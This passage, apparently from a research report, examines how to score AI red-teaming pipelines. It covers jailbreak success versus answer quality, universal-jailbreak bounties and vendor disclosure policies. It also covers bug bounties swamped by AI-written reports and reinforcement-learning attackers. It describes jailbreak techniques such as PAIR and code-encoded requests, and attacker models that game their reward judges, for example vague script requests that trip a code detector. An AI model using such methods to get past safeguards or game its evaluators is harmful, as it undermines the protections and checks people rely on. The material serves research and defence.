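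Counting the findings above a severity threshold limits how much any one mistake can change the score, and the method is easy to explain to managers. However, a threshold of 7.0 counts a 7.0 and a 10 equally and excludes a 6.9. It also excludes minor flaws that an attacker could combine into a serious one.

An owner deciding whether to release a product may care most about the single worst finding. But if pipelines are scored that way, one with six Critical findings scores no higher than one with a single Critical finding. The score also rewards reporting more minor findings, because triagers may wrongly rate one as Critical. If they do this for 2% of minor findings, a pipeline with one minor finding has a 2% chance of a Critical result, while a pipeline with twenty has a 33% chance.

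Owners can avoid much of this arithmetic by reporting the number of confirmed findings in each severity band. When they need a single number, steeper weights are the best of these options if someone checks the Critical ratings especially carefully.

### When a jailbreak works but the answer doesn't

A jailbroken model may comply and still give a useless answer. Testers cannot easily measure this on dangerous requests, because only an expert can tell whether bomb instructions would work, and testers rarely have an unrestricted version of the model for comparison. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They told some models not to answer questions about biology or mathematics, and retrained others to refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to be about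 bombs or drug trafficking, which set off the model's own safeguards. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and checked the answers.

The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The jailbroken accuracy includes only questions that the model answered, so a refusal does not count as a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. When PAIR, the attack in which an attacker model keeps rewriting the request, got past an instruction to refuse, the tax was as high as 91%, close to the study's maximum of 92%. At 91%, the model would get only about 8% of its answers right. Some of this loss may occur because the attacker model changes the question while rewriting it. Other attacks, including one that fills the prompt with examples of an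 AI answering forbidden questions, reduced accuracy little or not at all.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%. A ranking by attack success rate (ASR) can therefore be the reverse of a ranking by usable answers. For example, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time but reduces accuracy by 80% yields 18% of the correct answers that an unrestricted model would give, while an attack that succeeds 40% of the time with no loss of accuracy yields 40%.

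In the 2025 study, jailbroken larger Llama models lost about as much performance as smaller ones. That no longer holds for newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people experienced in attacking real safeguards. For each one, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Under the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost only about 2%.

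One explanation is that many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in code, which weaker models fail to decode. The loss was also larger on questions that required several steps of reasoning than on recall questions. In a preliminary test of longer agentic tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost 40% on average. Multiple-choice questions may therefore understate how much a jailbreak interferes with complicated work.

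Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. So a compliant answer from a weak model may deserve a lower severity rating, but raters should assume that an answer from a leading model is about as good as its normal work until tests show otherwise.

### Why universal jailbreaks earn the most

A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most or all requests in a dangerous field. Building a weapon or breaking into a company takes many steps, and an attacker whose jailbreak works for only one of them has to find another for the next. Anthropic gives this as a reason for including breadth in its severity scale. A universal jailbreak is also evidence of a general weakness in the safeguards, while a jailbreak for one question may reveal only a gap in one topic.

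Anthropic's bounties have followed this logic. In 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single one that could make a Claude model answer all ten forbidden questions. The model was protected by an early version of the company's classifiers, which block dangerous requests and replies. The 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, and none succeeded. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week, with eight levels to pass. Four of the 339 participants passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and the company paid $55,000 in total.

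These rules discourage volume. In the first bounty, a participant with a thousand jailbreaks would have earned nothing if each worked on only one of the ten questions. The rules may also leave useful partial findings unreported, and there are few other places to send them. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks.

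Testers can also measure severity by the cost of a reliable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, describes attacks on four leading models under identical conditions. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. Dollars can be meaningfully added and divided, unlike severity points. But cost measures only how easy a jailbreak is to obtain, and a cheap jailbreak for harmless requests would still be unimportant.

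### How well do raters agree?

Severity ratings can improve how a pipeline is scored only if different people would give roughly the same ratings. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they applied parts of the scale inconsistently, even to common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again later, 68% gave different severity ratings. Different people would probably disagree with one another at least as much as these users disagreed with their own earlier ratings. Shen and colleagues attribute the inconsistency partly to ambiguous definitions and partly to assessors who do not follow the CVSS documentation.

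Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos Preview look much better. Expert contractors reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98% (Carlini et al., 2026). The ratings therefore differed by one level in about 18 reports and by more than that in about four.

Strong agreement is easier to reach when most reports belong to the same level. If 80% of the reports were High, a model that rated everything High would agree with the experts 80% of the time. Reviewers who see a model's rating and arguments before giving their own rating may also drift towards the model's. If weights quadruple with each level, a one-level mistake makes a finding count for four times as much as it should, or a quarter as much. In a stronger test, experts would rate the reports without seeing the model's ratings, and the results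 would be published separately for each level.

People who find flaws have a reason to overrate their severity. Bounties pay more for severe flaws, and companies that sell security tools or vulnerability-finding models benefit from impressive findings. In many programs, a bounty hunter who rates a Medium flaw as High risks little, since the worst likely outcome is that staff lower the rating. If even one in five such claims gets through, the hunter earns more by exaggerating.

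Vendors have the opposite motive, because a lower rating saves them money and gives them more time for repairs. Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says AI companies contest the severity of FAR.AI's findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI is itself a finder, so this is one side's account. In some projects, including curl, the maintainers set the severity. It is better to score a pipeline using severity ratings from someone who has no stake in the result and has not seen the finder's rating.

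### What vendors accept as a flaw

Vendors disagree about both how severe a finding is and whether it is a flaw at all. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public channel for reporting flaws at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many times policies explicitly included or excluded some of the main types of AI flaw.

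| Type of flaw | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its replies | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Invented facts | 1 | 6 |

The vendors agree most about flaws that break an ordinary security rule, whatever the technique. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. They agree least about what a model writes. Eight vendors excluded some AI issues because reporters could not demonstrate enough impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the behaviour was not reproducible. Google excludes jailbreaks partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

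That argument works for a rude chatbot, since the person who sees the reply asked for it. It fails when the reply helps the user harm someone else, which is why bounties for universal jailbreaks exist. Vendors' reporting policies also don't match the problems the public experiences. Content problems such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation made up 41% of the reported AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports of them.

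Payments vary just as much. Of 33 bounty programs that published prices for AI flaws, 20 used the same prices as for ordinary flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program's highest reward for an AI flaw exceeded its highest reward for an ordinary one.

The counts in the table are small, and a policy that does not mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code, although its policy does not mention AI. Policies also change quickly. The study's data end in August 2025, when OpenAI accepted reports about its models' behaviour only through a separate, unpaid channel. OpenAI opened its safety bounty seven months later.

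A pipeline's precision depends partly on who receives its reports. If a pipeline sent the same working jailbreak to the 11 vendors whose policies mention jailbreaks, three would accept it as an eligible finding and eight would reject it. We can compare the precision of two pipelines tested on different vendors' products only if someone rates all their findings under one written policy.

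## What happened to bug bounties when reports became cheap to write?

A bug bounty pays outsiders only for reports that the receiving team accepts. For years this kept bad reports manageable, because a convincing report about complicated software took hours of skilled work. Language models cut that to minutes. In 2026, several large bounty programs stopped paying, stopped accepting some kinds of report, or limited who could submit. Crediting a red-teaming pipeline for confirmed findings, with no penalty for the rest, recreates the incentives that led people to overwhelm those programs.

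### curl's bounty, 2019 to 2026

The best-documented case is curl, because its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on its security reports. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) says curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Seven people, most of whom do not work on curl full time, handle the reports.

The curl project launched its bug bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. Five and a half years later, Stenberg called it an undisputed success in *curl bug-bounty stats*. The team had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, a confirmed rate of about 15%. Another 92 reports described ordinary bugs, and 311 described no bug. Those 311 did little damage because the team could usually dismiss a bad report within minutes.

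Well-written false reports took longer to reject. On December 28, 2023, a HackerOne user with a decent record reported a buffer overflow (an error in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory) in curl's WebSocket code. The report was in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times, could not find the overflow and asked the reporter where it was. The reporter answered with one made-up claim after another, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

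By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports to curl had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). About 20% were "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless machine-written reports, and many of the others looked suspiciously similar. Each report took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, and some members of the team had only about three hours a week for curl. The total was 1.5 to 12 hours per report, which means 10 to 80 hours of checking for each confirmed vulnerability if 15% of reports are confirmed, and 30 to 240 hours if 5% are.

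The rate then fell below 5%, and curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026. The bounty had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. Stenberg blamed the slop, a decline in the reports people wrote themselves, and reporters who argued at length for a high severity but would not help fix the bug. Stenberg also suspected that the money attracted bad reports. HackerOne's figures only partly support this. Over the previous four quarters, the number of reports had risen sharply at curl but changed little at Ruby, Node.js and Rails, which also paid bounties, so money alone cannot explain why curl suffered first.

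Stenberg wrote in the *Daniel's week* email of February 12, 2026 that reports had become less frequent after the payments ended, although slop still arrived. The project had moved its reporting to GitHub at the same time, so either change could have caused the drop. On March 1 the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub's system lacked basic features such as a way to publish reports marked as invalid.

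From March the reports to curl were far better. According to a summary of Stenberg's post on what he called "high-quality chaos", the confirmed rate returned to about 15% or 16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance. When someone on social media asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Django and other projects described the same trend. This supports his explanation, since curl's decision to stop paying could hardly have improved the reports to Firefox.

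Better reports did not reduce the team's work. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate. If volume doubles and the confirmed rate rises from 5% to 15%, a team confirms six times as many vulnerabilities and still receives about 80% more unconfirmed reports. The team must also patch each confirmed flaw, find out when it entered the code and write a public advisory. Stenberg was spending almost all day on this work and worried about the health of the rest of the team.

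By November 2026, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, nearly as many as the bounty had produced in almost seven years. Most were minor. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the October release would fix 22 flaws, one of them rated HIGH, the second-highest of curl's four severity levels. The project had last published a HIGH flaw in October 2023.

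Since October 26, curl has asked people to report flaws of LOW or MEDIUM severity on its public issue tracker. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, invites anyone to comment on whether a report describes a vulnerability and how serious it is. The change lets outsiders help judge reports and fix flaws, though it does not reduce the number of reports. It also gives attackers slightly more time to use a flaw before users can install a fixed version, which is why HIGH and CRITICAL reports remain private. Stenberg thinks a reporter is unlikely to post a HIGH flaw publicly by mistake, because reporters almost never understate their findings.

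The curl team considered ignoring LOW flaws, but a reporter can appeal when curl refuses to issue a CVE, and another organisation may then issue one. The team instead raised the standard for LOW, so a bug that occurs only with a bizarre combination of options now counts as an ordinary bug. The confirmed rate will therefore fall somewhat even if the reports stay the same.

### Forty-five reports from one scanner

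In late October curl enrolled in OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for security flaws. On November 5 an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities, one rated MEDIUM and 44 rated LOW, along with 23 ordinary bugs that the team had not yet examined. Most of the 45 reports included a reproducer, and many included a suggested patch. Stenberg gives the team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

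| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all LOW | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Plainly wrong | 1 | 2% |

The plainly wrong report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner's precision is 11% if only vulnerabilities count as real and 91% if every genuine defect does. The higher figure is close to the 94.2% that Anthropic publishes for its wider programme. The lower one is below curl's usual rate for 2026, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. Five vulnerabilities in 45 reports are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 24%. The stricter standard for LOW may also explain part of the shortfall.

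OSS Scanner's share of ordinary bugs is much more distinctive. Earlier in the year, about 43% of vulnerability reports described ordinary bugs and about 15% were confirmed as vulnerabilities, so roughly 58% identified something worth repairing, compared with 91% of the scanner's. OSS Scanner was better than the average reporter at finding defects, but it classified far too many of them as vulnerabilities. If it had listed the 36 ordinary bugs with its other 23, the findings and repairs would have been the same, but it would have claimed only nine vulnerabilities, and five of them (56%) would have been real.

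Curl's maintainers agreed with the scanner's severity rating in only four of 45 cases. They lowered the one MEDIUM rating to LOW and found no security problem in the other 40. Agreement was 89% in Anthropic's own test of Claude Mythos Preview, where contractors judged the ratings. The two tests covered different software, but curl's maintainers also know things that contractors may not, such as which combinations of options people use. Stenberg says that no user had ever run into most of the bugs the scanner found, and that curl may reconsider its participation if the findings remain so trivial.

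On September 15, about six weeks before curl enrolled, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same service, OSS Scanner, to find one of curl's worst flaws in years. It was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. A malicious server could exploit it during an upload to run its own code on the user's computer. The attack requires an upload of about the right size and a particular arrangement of memory, so Stenberg expects most attempts to cause only a crash and rated the flaw HIGH instead of CRITICAL. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

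Adding this finding to the November batch brings the total to six vulnerabilities in 46 reports, which raises precision only from 11% to 13%. If each severity level is weighted four times as heavily as the one below it, Tong's report counts for about three times as much as the whole batch. One such report might still justify a year of trivial batches.

However, a person was responsible for the September report. Tong supplied a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and Stenberg praised it highly. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many weaker candidates Tong discarded first. The November email was automatic, and curl's maintainers sorted the findings themselves. Results from AI-assisted reviews also vary a lot from run to run. A scan of curl with Mythos in May covered the code for HTTP/2, the protocol involved in the September flaw, and reported no memory errors. If the flaw was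 already there, the scan missed it. According to the *Daniel's week* email of June 12, 2026, a week-long review that month by the security firm Trail of Bits, probably with OpenAI's models, produced 22 issues, and curl had so far accepted one as a vulnerability.

### Google, the Internet Bug Bounty and Apple

Google's bug bounty for its open-source software, such as the Go programming language and the Angular web framework, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities on October 1, 2026. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reports that Google blamed a surge of machine-generated reports, nearly all of them invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that the program had paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw and still accepts reports about the supply chain. Google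 has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

The same program had first tried a milder remedy. In March, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026), it began requiring stronger proof because many reports contained made-up steps for triggering a bug or described bugs with little effect on security. Six months later the program paused anyway. One likely reason is that people can still send reports without the required proof, and somebody has to open each report to see what is missing.

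Google still offers bug bounties. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) reports that Google now asks for short reports with little more than a reproducer in its Android and Chrome programs. Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026, although it lowered some individual rewards.

The Internet Bug Bounty stopped for a different reason. This fund, run through HackerOne, had financed rewards for open-source projects, including curl's for several years. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said AI had made bugs easier to find, but open-source projects had not gained a matching capacity to fix them. True reports add to that problem just as false ones do. When the fund paid for a curl flaw, only 20% of the money went to curl,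 which had to fix it.

When the fund paused, Node.js, a platform for running JavaScript on servers, stopped paying for reports. *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the volunteer project has no budget of its own for rewards. The project still accepts reports and promises the same response times. Computing reported that Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, paused its bounty in April because of low-quality reports.

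Apple kept its bounty but published rules that let it stop processing reports from anyone who repeatedly submits ineligible ones, such as theoretical problems or AI findings that nobody has checked. Each suspension lasts 180 days, and after more than two suspensions Apple may remove the person permanently. A suspended researcher can still get a report read by giving especially strong proof, such as capturing a "target flag". Apple places these flags in parts of its systems that a researcher can reach only by defeating the protection.

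A second restriction also applies to people who submit accurate reports. In June 2026, Apple capped how many new reports one person can have open and added a 30-day waiting period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. Researchers can ask for a higher limit.

### When a submission pays

Consider someone who has a possible flaw and must decide whether to report it. Let p be the chance that the team accepts the report, R the reward, c the cost of preparing the report, and F the penalty for an invalid one. The expected profit is:

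profit = p × R − (1 − p) × F − c

Setting this above zero and solving for p gives the condition under which a report is worth sending:

p > (c + F) / (R + F)

A flaw in curl rated LOW earned about $500. Suppose a careful report took $100 worth of work and there was no penalty for an invalid one. Sending a report was then profitable on average only if its chance of acceptance was above 100/500, or 20%. If a language model cuts the cost of a report to $1, the threshold drops to 0.2%, and a report with one chance in 400 of being right is worth sending. Adding a $50 penalty for invalid reports raises the threshold to 51/550, or 9.3%.

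An invented example shows how these thresholds affect the team that receives the reports. A bounty hunter has 1,000 possible findings. Ten have a 50% chance of acceptance, 90 have a 10% chance and 900 have a 0.5% chance. The team takes three hours to check each report.

| Cost per report | Penalty | Threshold | Reports sent | Expected real flaws | Precision | Team's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
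| $100 | $0 | 20% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 30 |
| $1 | $0 | 0.2% | 1,000 | 18.5 | 1.9% | 3,000 |
| $1 | $50 | 9.3% | 100 | 14 | 14% | 300 |

The hunter does find more flaws when reports are cheap to write, and the middle 90 findings are probably worth having, at 30 hours of checking per real flaw. The last 900 add only 4.5 flaws, at 600 hours of checking per flaw. The hunter sends them anyway, because they bring in an expected $1,350 after costs and someone else spends the 2,700 hours checking them.

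Lowering rewards does little to deter reports that are unlikely to be valid. If a report costs $1 to write and there is no penalty for an invalid one, halving the reward from $500 to $250 raises the break-even chance of being valid only from 0.2% to 0.4%, and even a $50 reward raises it only to 2%. A penalty is far more effective because its size does not depend on the cost of writing a report. A similar calculation applies to trained attacker models, with points in place of dollars.

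Economists and computer scientists had studied invalid bug reports before language models made the problem acute. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (2016), by Aron Laszka, Mingyi Zhao and Jens Grossklags, models hackers who choose how much effort to put into checking their findings before submitting them. Hackers submit invalid reports partly because much of the benefit of careful checking goes to the organisation. The paper compares the standard remedies and proposes another that lets each hacker do the amount of checking that is best for them.

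Their emphasis on checking fits the events of 2026 well. AI made reports easy to produce, but checking them remained a separate step that senders could skip. Their interest in differences between hackers is just as relevant, because a rule strict enough to stop someone who carelessly sends 1,000 reports may also stop a careful beginner who sends one.

The simple threshold assumes that reporters know how likely their reports are to be accepted. Many of curl's worst reporters seemed to believe they were helping, and Stenberg thought AI companies' marketing had misled them. Someone who spends $1 on a report and puts its chance of acceptance at 90% expects to make $449 without a penalty and $444 with a $50 penalty, so the penalty will not deter them. They might learn from their first loss, but enough newcomers making their first mistake can still keep a small team busy.

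R includes more than money. In December 2025, curl fixed a bug that occurred only when a web address began with a dot, and decided that the bug did not deserve a CVE. The reporter disputed the decision, and the case went on until late June 2026, long after the bounty had ended, when MITRE ruled in curl's favour. The reporter evidently saw some value in a public identifier, as may anyone building a career or selling a scanning tool.

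### What the remedies cost honest newcomers

Reputation systems are the oldest remedy. HackerOne lowers a user's score when a team closes a report as not applicable. The penalty matters to established researchers, but a newcomer has no reputation to lose and can open another account, so F is close to zero for the people who send most of the bad reports. Stenberg considered even bans ineffective.

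Some programs therefore require a good record before they accept a report. Node.js received more than 30 reports between mid-December 2025 and mid-January 2026, which was more than its volunteers could handle. It began to require a minimum "signal", HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), newcomers without a score have been unable to use the reporting form since February 19 and must contact the security staff on Slack instead. Honest beginners can still get through, but they have to persuade a busy volunteer to talk to them before anyone has seen their evidence.

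GitHub (2026) adopted a softer version in July. A researcher below the required signal can submit up to four reports to its public bounty. GitHub also created an invitation-only program with much higher rewards for people who have already reported one critical flaw, two high-severity ones, four medium or seven low.

| Severity | Public reward | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
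| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Four trial submissions are usually enough for a strong newcomer to get a report accepted, but often too few for an average one. If each report has a 50% chance of acceptance, the chance that all four fail is 6%. At the 15% rate that curl considered normal, about half of newcomers (52%) would use up their trial without a success. Someone who invents reports can also get four more submissions with each new account, unless HackerOne detects the link between accounts.

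curl's early figures suggest how much a program could lose by closing the door to unknown people. Of the first 69 rewards, 44 went to just five researchers, including 25 to Harry Sintonen. A program open only to those five would have kept 64% of the rewarded flaws. The other 25 flaws came from 22 people who earned one or two rewards each, and the five regulars had to send a first report too.

Limits on volume hurt a different group, researchers who find real flaws quickly. Bynario, a seven-person Italian start-up, had reported eight flaws to Apple in 2025 and five in 2026 when Apple's system blocked further submissions. One of the earlier flaws had led to a patch. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) reports that Bynario had used an OpenAI model to find more than 50 possible macOS flaws in three weeks. One of these, with an estimated black-market value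 of $100,000 to $200,000, could allegedly give an attacker full control of a Mac. Apple contacted the company and began to review its findings after the *Financial Times* took up the story. Most researchers who reach the limit can't count on press coverage, but they can ask Apple to raise it.

A fee that the team refunds for valid reports is the most direct way to penalize invalid ones, and it works well in the model. It has a modest effect on careful people. For a report that costs $100 to prepare, a $50 fee raises the threshold only from 20% to 27%. But $50 is much harder for a student in a poor country to pay than for a security company. Stenberg rejected the idea because it would exclude some people with genuine findings, and because international payments, refunds and disputes would create more work. When he first considered a fee in 2025, neither curl nor HackerOne had a system for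 collecting one. In the post that ended the bounty, he left open the possibility that curl might need a fee later.

Requiring a reproducer, a working demonstration of the flaw, penalises false reports without charging a fee. Reporters can usually produce one for a real flaw, often easily with AI tools, but not for an imaginary one. The reproducer also gives the team a test for the repair, which it would otherwise have to write itself. The requirement demands more skill from beginners, although meeting it has become easier, as has writing reports.

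A reproducer proves that something happens, but people must still decide whether it matters for security. OSS Scanner's reports came with reproducers and 91% described real defects, yet only 11% described vulnerabilities. Apple's target flags can prove more, because anyone who captures one has crossed a boundary that Apple chose to protect. They are not available for every kind of flaw, and Apple has had to rule out brute-force attempts to capture them. Where they are available, they are also the fairest of these remedies to unknown researchers, who can prove a claim without a record, a fee or a personal contact.

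Ending payment sets R to zero for anyone interested only in money. This has worked better for curl than critics might have expected. Curl has received plenty of reports since March 2026, and many are good. Google was still paying for reports to its open-source program in October, when it described most automated submissions as invalid, even though good tools had been widely available for months. The difference suggests that rewards attract people who do not check their findings, but the evidence is weak because the two programs cover different software and define valid reports differently.

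When a program stops paying, the people who need the income lose out. In a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, the analyst Pareekh Jain warned that GitHub's earlier decision to replace some cash rewards with merchandise could drive away new and independent researchers. AI companies and sellers of security tools can afford to report flaws for publicity, so an unpaid program may come to depend on them, which suits a project only as long as their interests match its own.

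curl also tried refusing all reports for a month. In July 2026 it closed its HackerOne form, and the maintainers used the time to rest, review waiting contributions and improve the documentation. Stenberg knew of only one report that arrived anyway, by private email, and no emergency occurred. When the month ended, Stenberg could not yet tell whether attackers had benefited, and expected a backlog with more duplicates than usual. A pause can protect a team's health, but the flaws remain for anyone else to find.

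When teams cannot keep up with valid reports, bounty money may be better spent on repairs. Google now directs some researchers to a program that rewards security improvements to its open-source projects. Proposed code changes are also easier to screen than written claims. At curl, about 200 automated jobs test each change, and maintainers don't need to look at it until it passes. These tests do not show whether a change is necessary or repairs a vulnerability, but they reject much of the bad work with almost no effort from the team.

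## What do attacker models learn from the score they are trained on?

A bounty affects which findings people choose to report. Training an attacker model on a score has a more lasting effect, because it changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. If the score is flawed, the model will keep producing the attacks that earned high scores in training, even if testers later evaluate them with a better score.

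### How the training works

Developers usually train attackers by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. The attacker writes an attack, the target answers, and a judge gives the answer a score, which serves as the reward. Perez and colleagues trained an attacker this way in 2022.

Many recent studies use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attacks on the same goal with one another. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, describes a typical set-up. In each round, the attacker, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A smaller model, Phi-4-mini, answers all 1,536 attacks, and the HarmBench classifier gives each answer a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. The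 training software then calculates an advantage for each attack:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four of the 16 attacks on a request succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all 16 attacks fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

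Nothing in this calculation depends on whether a success is real, new or serious.

### Repeating one successful attack

Tava trained the attacker for 24 rounds in three ways: while also training the target to resist, with a fixed target, and with a trained target but half the attacker's usual learning rate. Tava measured diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, compared with the untrained attacker's. The table shows the results after training. Before training, 4% of attacks succeeded.

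| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Diversity remaining | Attacks with the most common four-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target also trained | 84% | 55% | 83–88% |
| Target fixed | 67% | 52% | 80–92% |
| Target also trained, attacker's learning rate halved | 53% | 71% | 62–77% |

The attacker abandoned alternatives that still worked. In the last six rounds of the first run, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and all others 52%. GRPO makes the others less likely because they do worse than average. If 60% of a group succeeds, an attack that works 52% of the time has an expected advantage of about (0.52 − 0.60) / 0.49, or −0.16. Tava recorded average advantages of −0.12 to −0.18 for attacks without the common opening in rounds 17 to 21. A small lead in success rate can therefore lead one pattern to replace the others.

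Tava did only one run of each kind. Nobody checked the classifier's verdicts by hand, so part of the lead could come from the classifier's biases. Attacks also became longer, which explains some of the fall in measured diversity. But three earlier runs, first described in Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), ended with similar diversity, between 60% and 64% of the starting value.

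Other reward systems have produced the same repetition. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, used graded scores from GPT-4.1 instead of a 0 or 1, and their attackers still settled on a few ways of framing a request. Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, counted an attack as successful if the target used a prohibited tool, which a program can check. The trained attacker succeeded on 67% of very difficult tasks, compared with 1.7% for the baseline, but its attacks converged on short, similar instructions.

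Repetition also matters when developers use the attacks to train the target. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a target alongside its attacker and reduced the success rate of HarmBench's tests against it from 18.8% to 4.7%. Against DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks unlike the attacker's own, the rate fell only from 39.3% to 24.0%. They suspect the narrow range of training attacks limited the improvement. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack.

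### Exploiting the judge's errors

A judge's mistakes do more damage in training than in a single test, because the attacker becomes better at causing them. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues saw this at NVIDIA when they used Garak's simple detectors as the reward (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, 2026). The malware detector only checks whether a reply contains code, because whether code is malicious often depends on context. The attacker learned to make vague requests for a security script. The replies often contained code, which earned a full reward whether or not it could do harm.

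The team then trained an attacker on 15 goals at once. A language model judged each reply by answering five yes/no questions written for the goal, and the researchers found no significant exploitation of this judge. They had also changed the goals and the prompts, so the better judge may not be the only reason. Success on the 15 goals, measured with the questions used in training, rose from 34% to 85%. On goals new to the attacker, with Garak's detectors as the judge, it rose only from 21% to 29%. New goals are harder for any trained model, so the gap does not prove that the attacker exploited the questions, but it is large enough that developers should not rely on the training judge's score alone.

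Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attackers often wrote the harmful answer themselves instead of getting the target to write it, so the researchers reduced the reward when an attack contained code blocks, headings or numbered lists. They also trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge and tested with the HarmBench classifier. Their best attacker still succeeded on 90% and 91% of the goals in two benchmarks, so its success does not depend only on peculiarities of GPT-4.1. However, the two judges could share some errors, and the human-labelled audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the HarmBench classifier unreliable on replies to attacks.

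### Preferring easy and mild failures

When every success earns one point, a mild failure that occurs in 60% of attempts earns 20 times as many points per attempt as a serious one that occurs in 3%. GRPO limits this problem when developers set precise goals, because it only compares attacks on the same goal. If a goal is loosely worded, the attacker can still earn the point with the mildest failure that counts.

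One of Padmakumar and colleagues' goals was to make the target produce ANSI escape sequences, control codes that change how a terminal behaves. Some of these codes are dangerous and others only colour the text, but the detector accepts both, so the attacker's successes included harmless formatting. For another goal, leaking personal data through a web link, many successful replies contained a placeholder instead of the user's address. The researchers note that small variations of these attacks could be harmful in a real agent, but the attacker received no extra reward for finding them.

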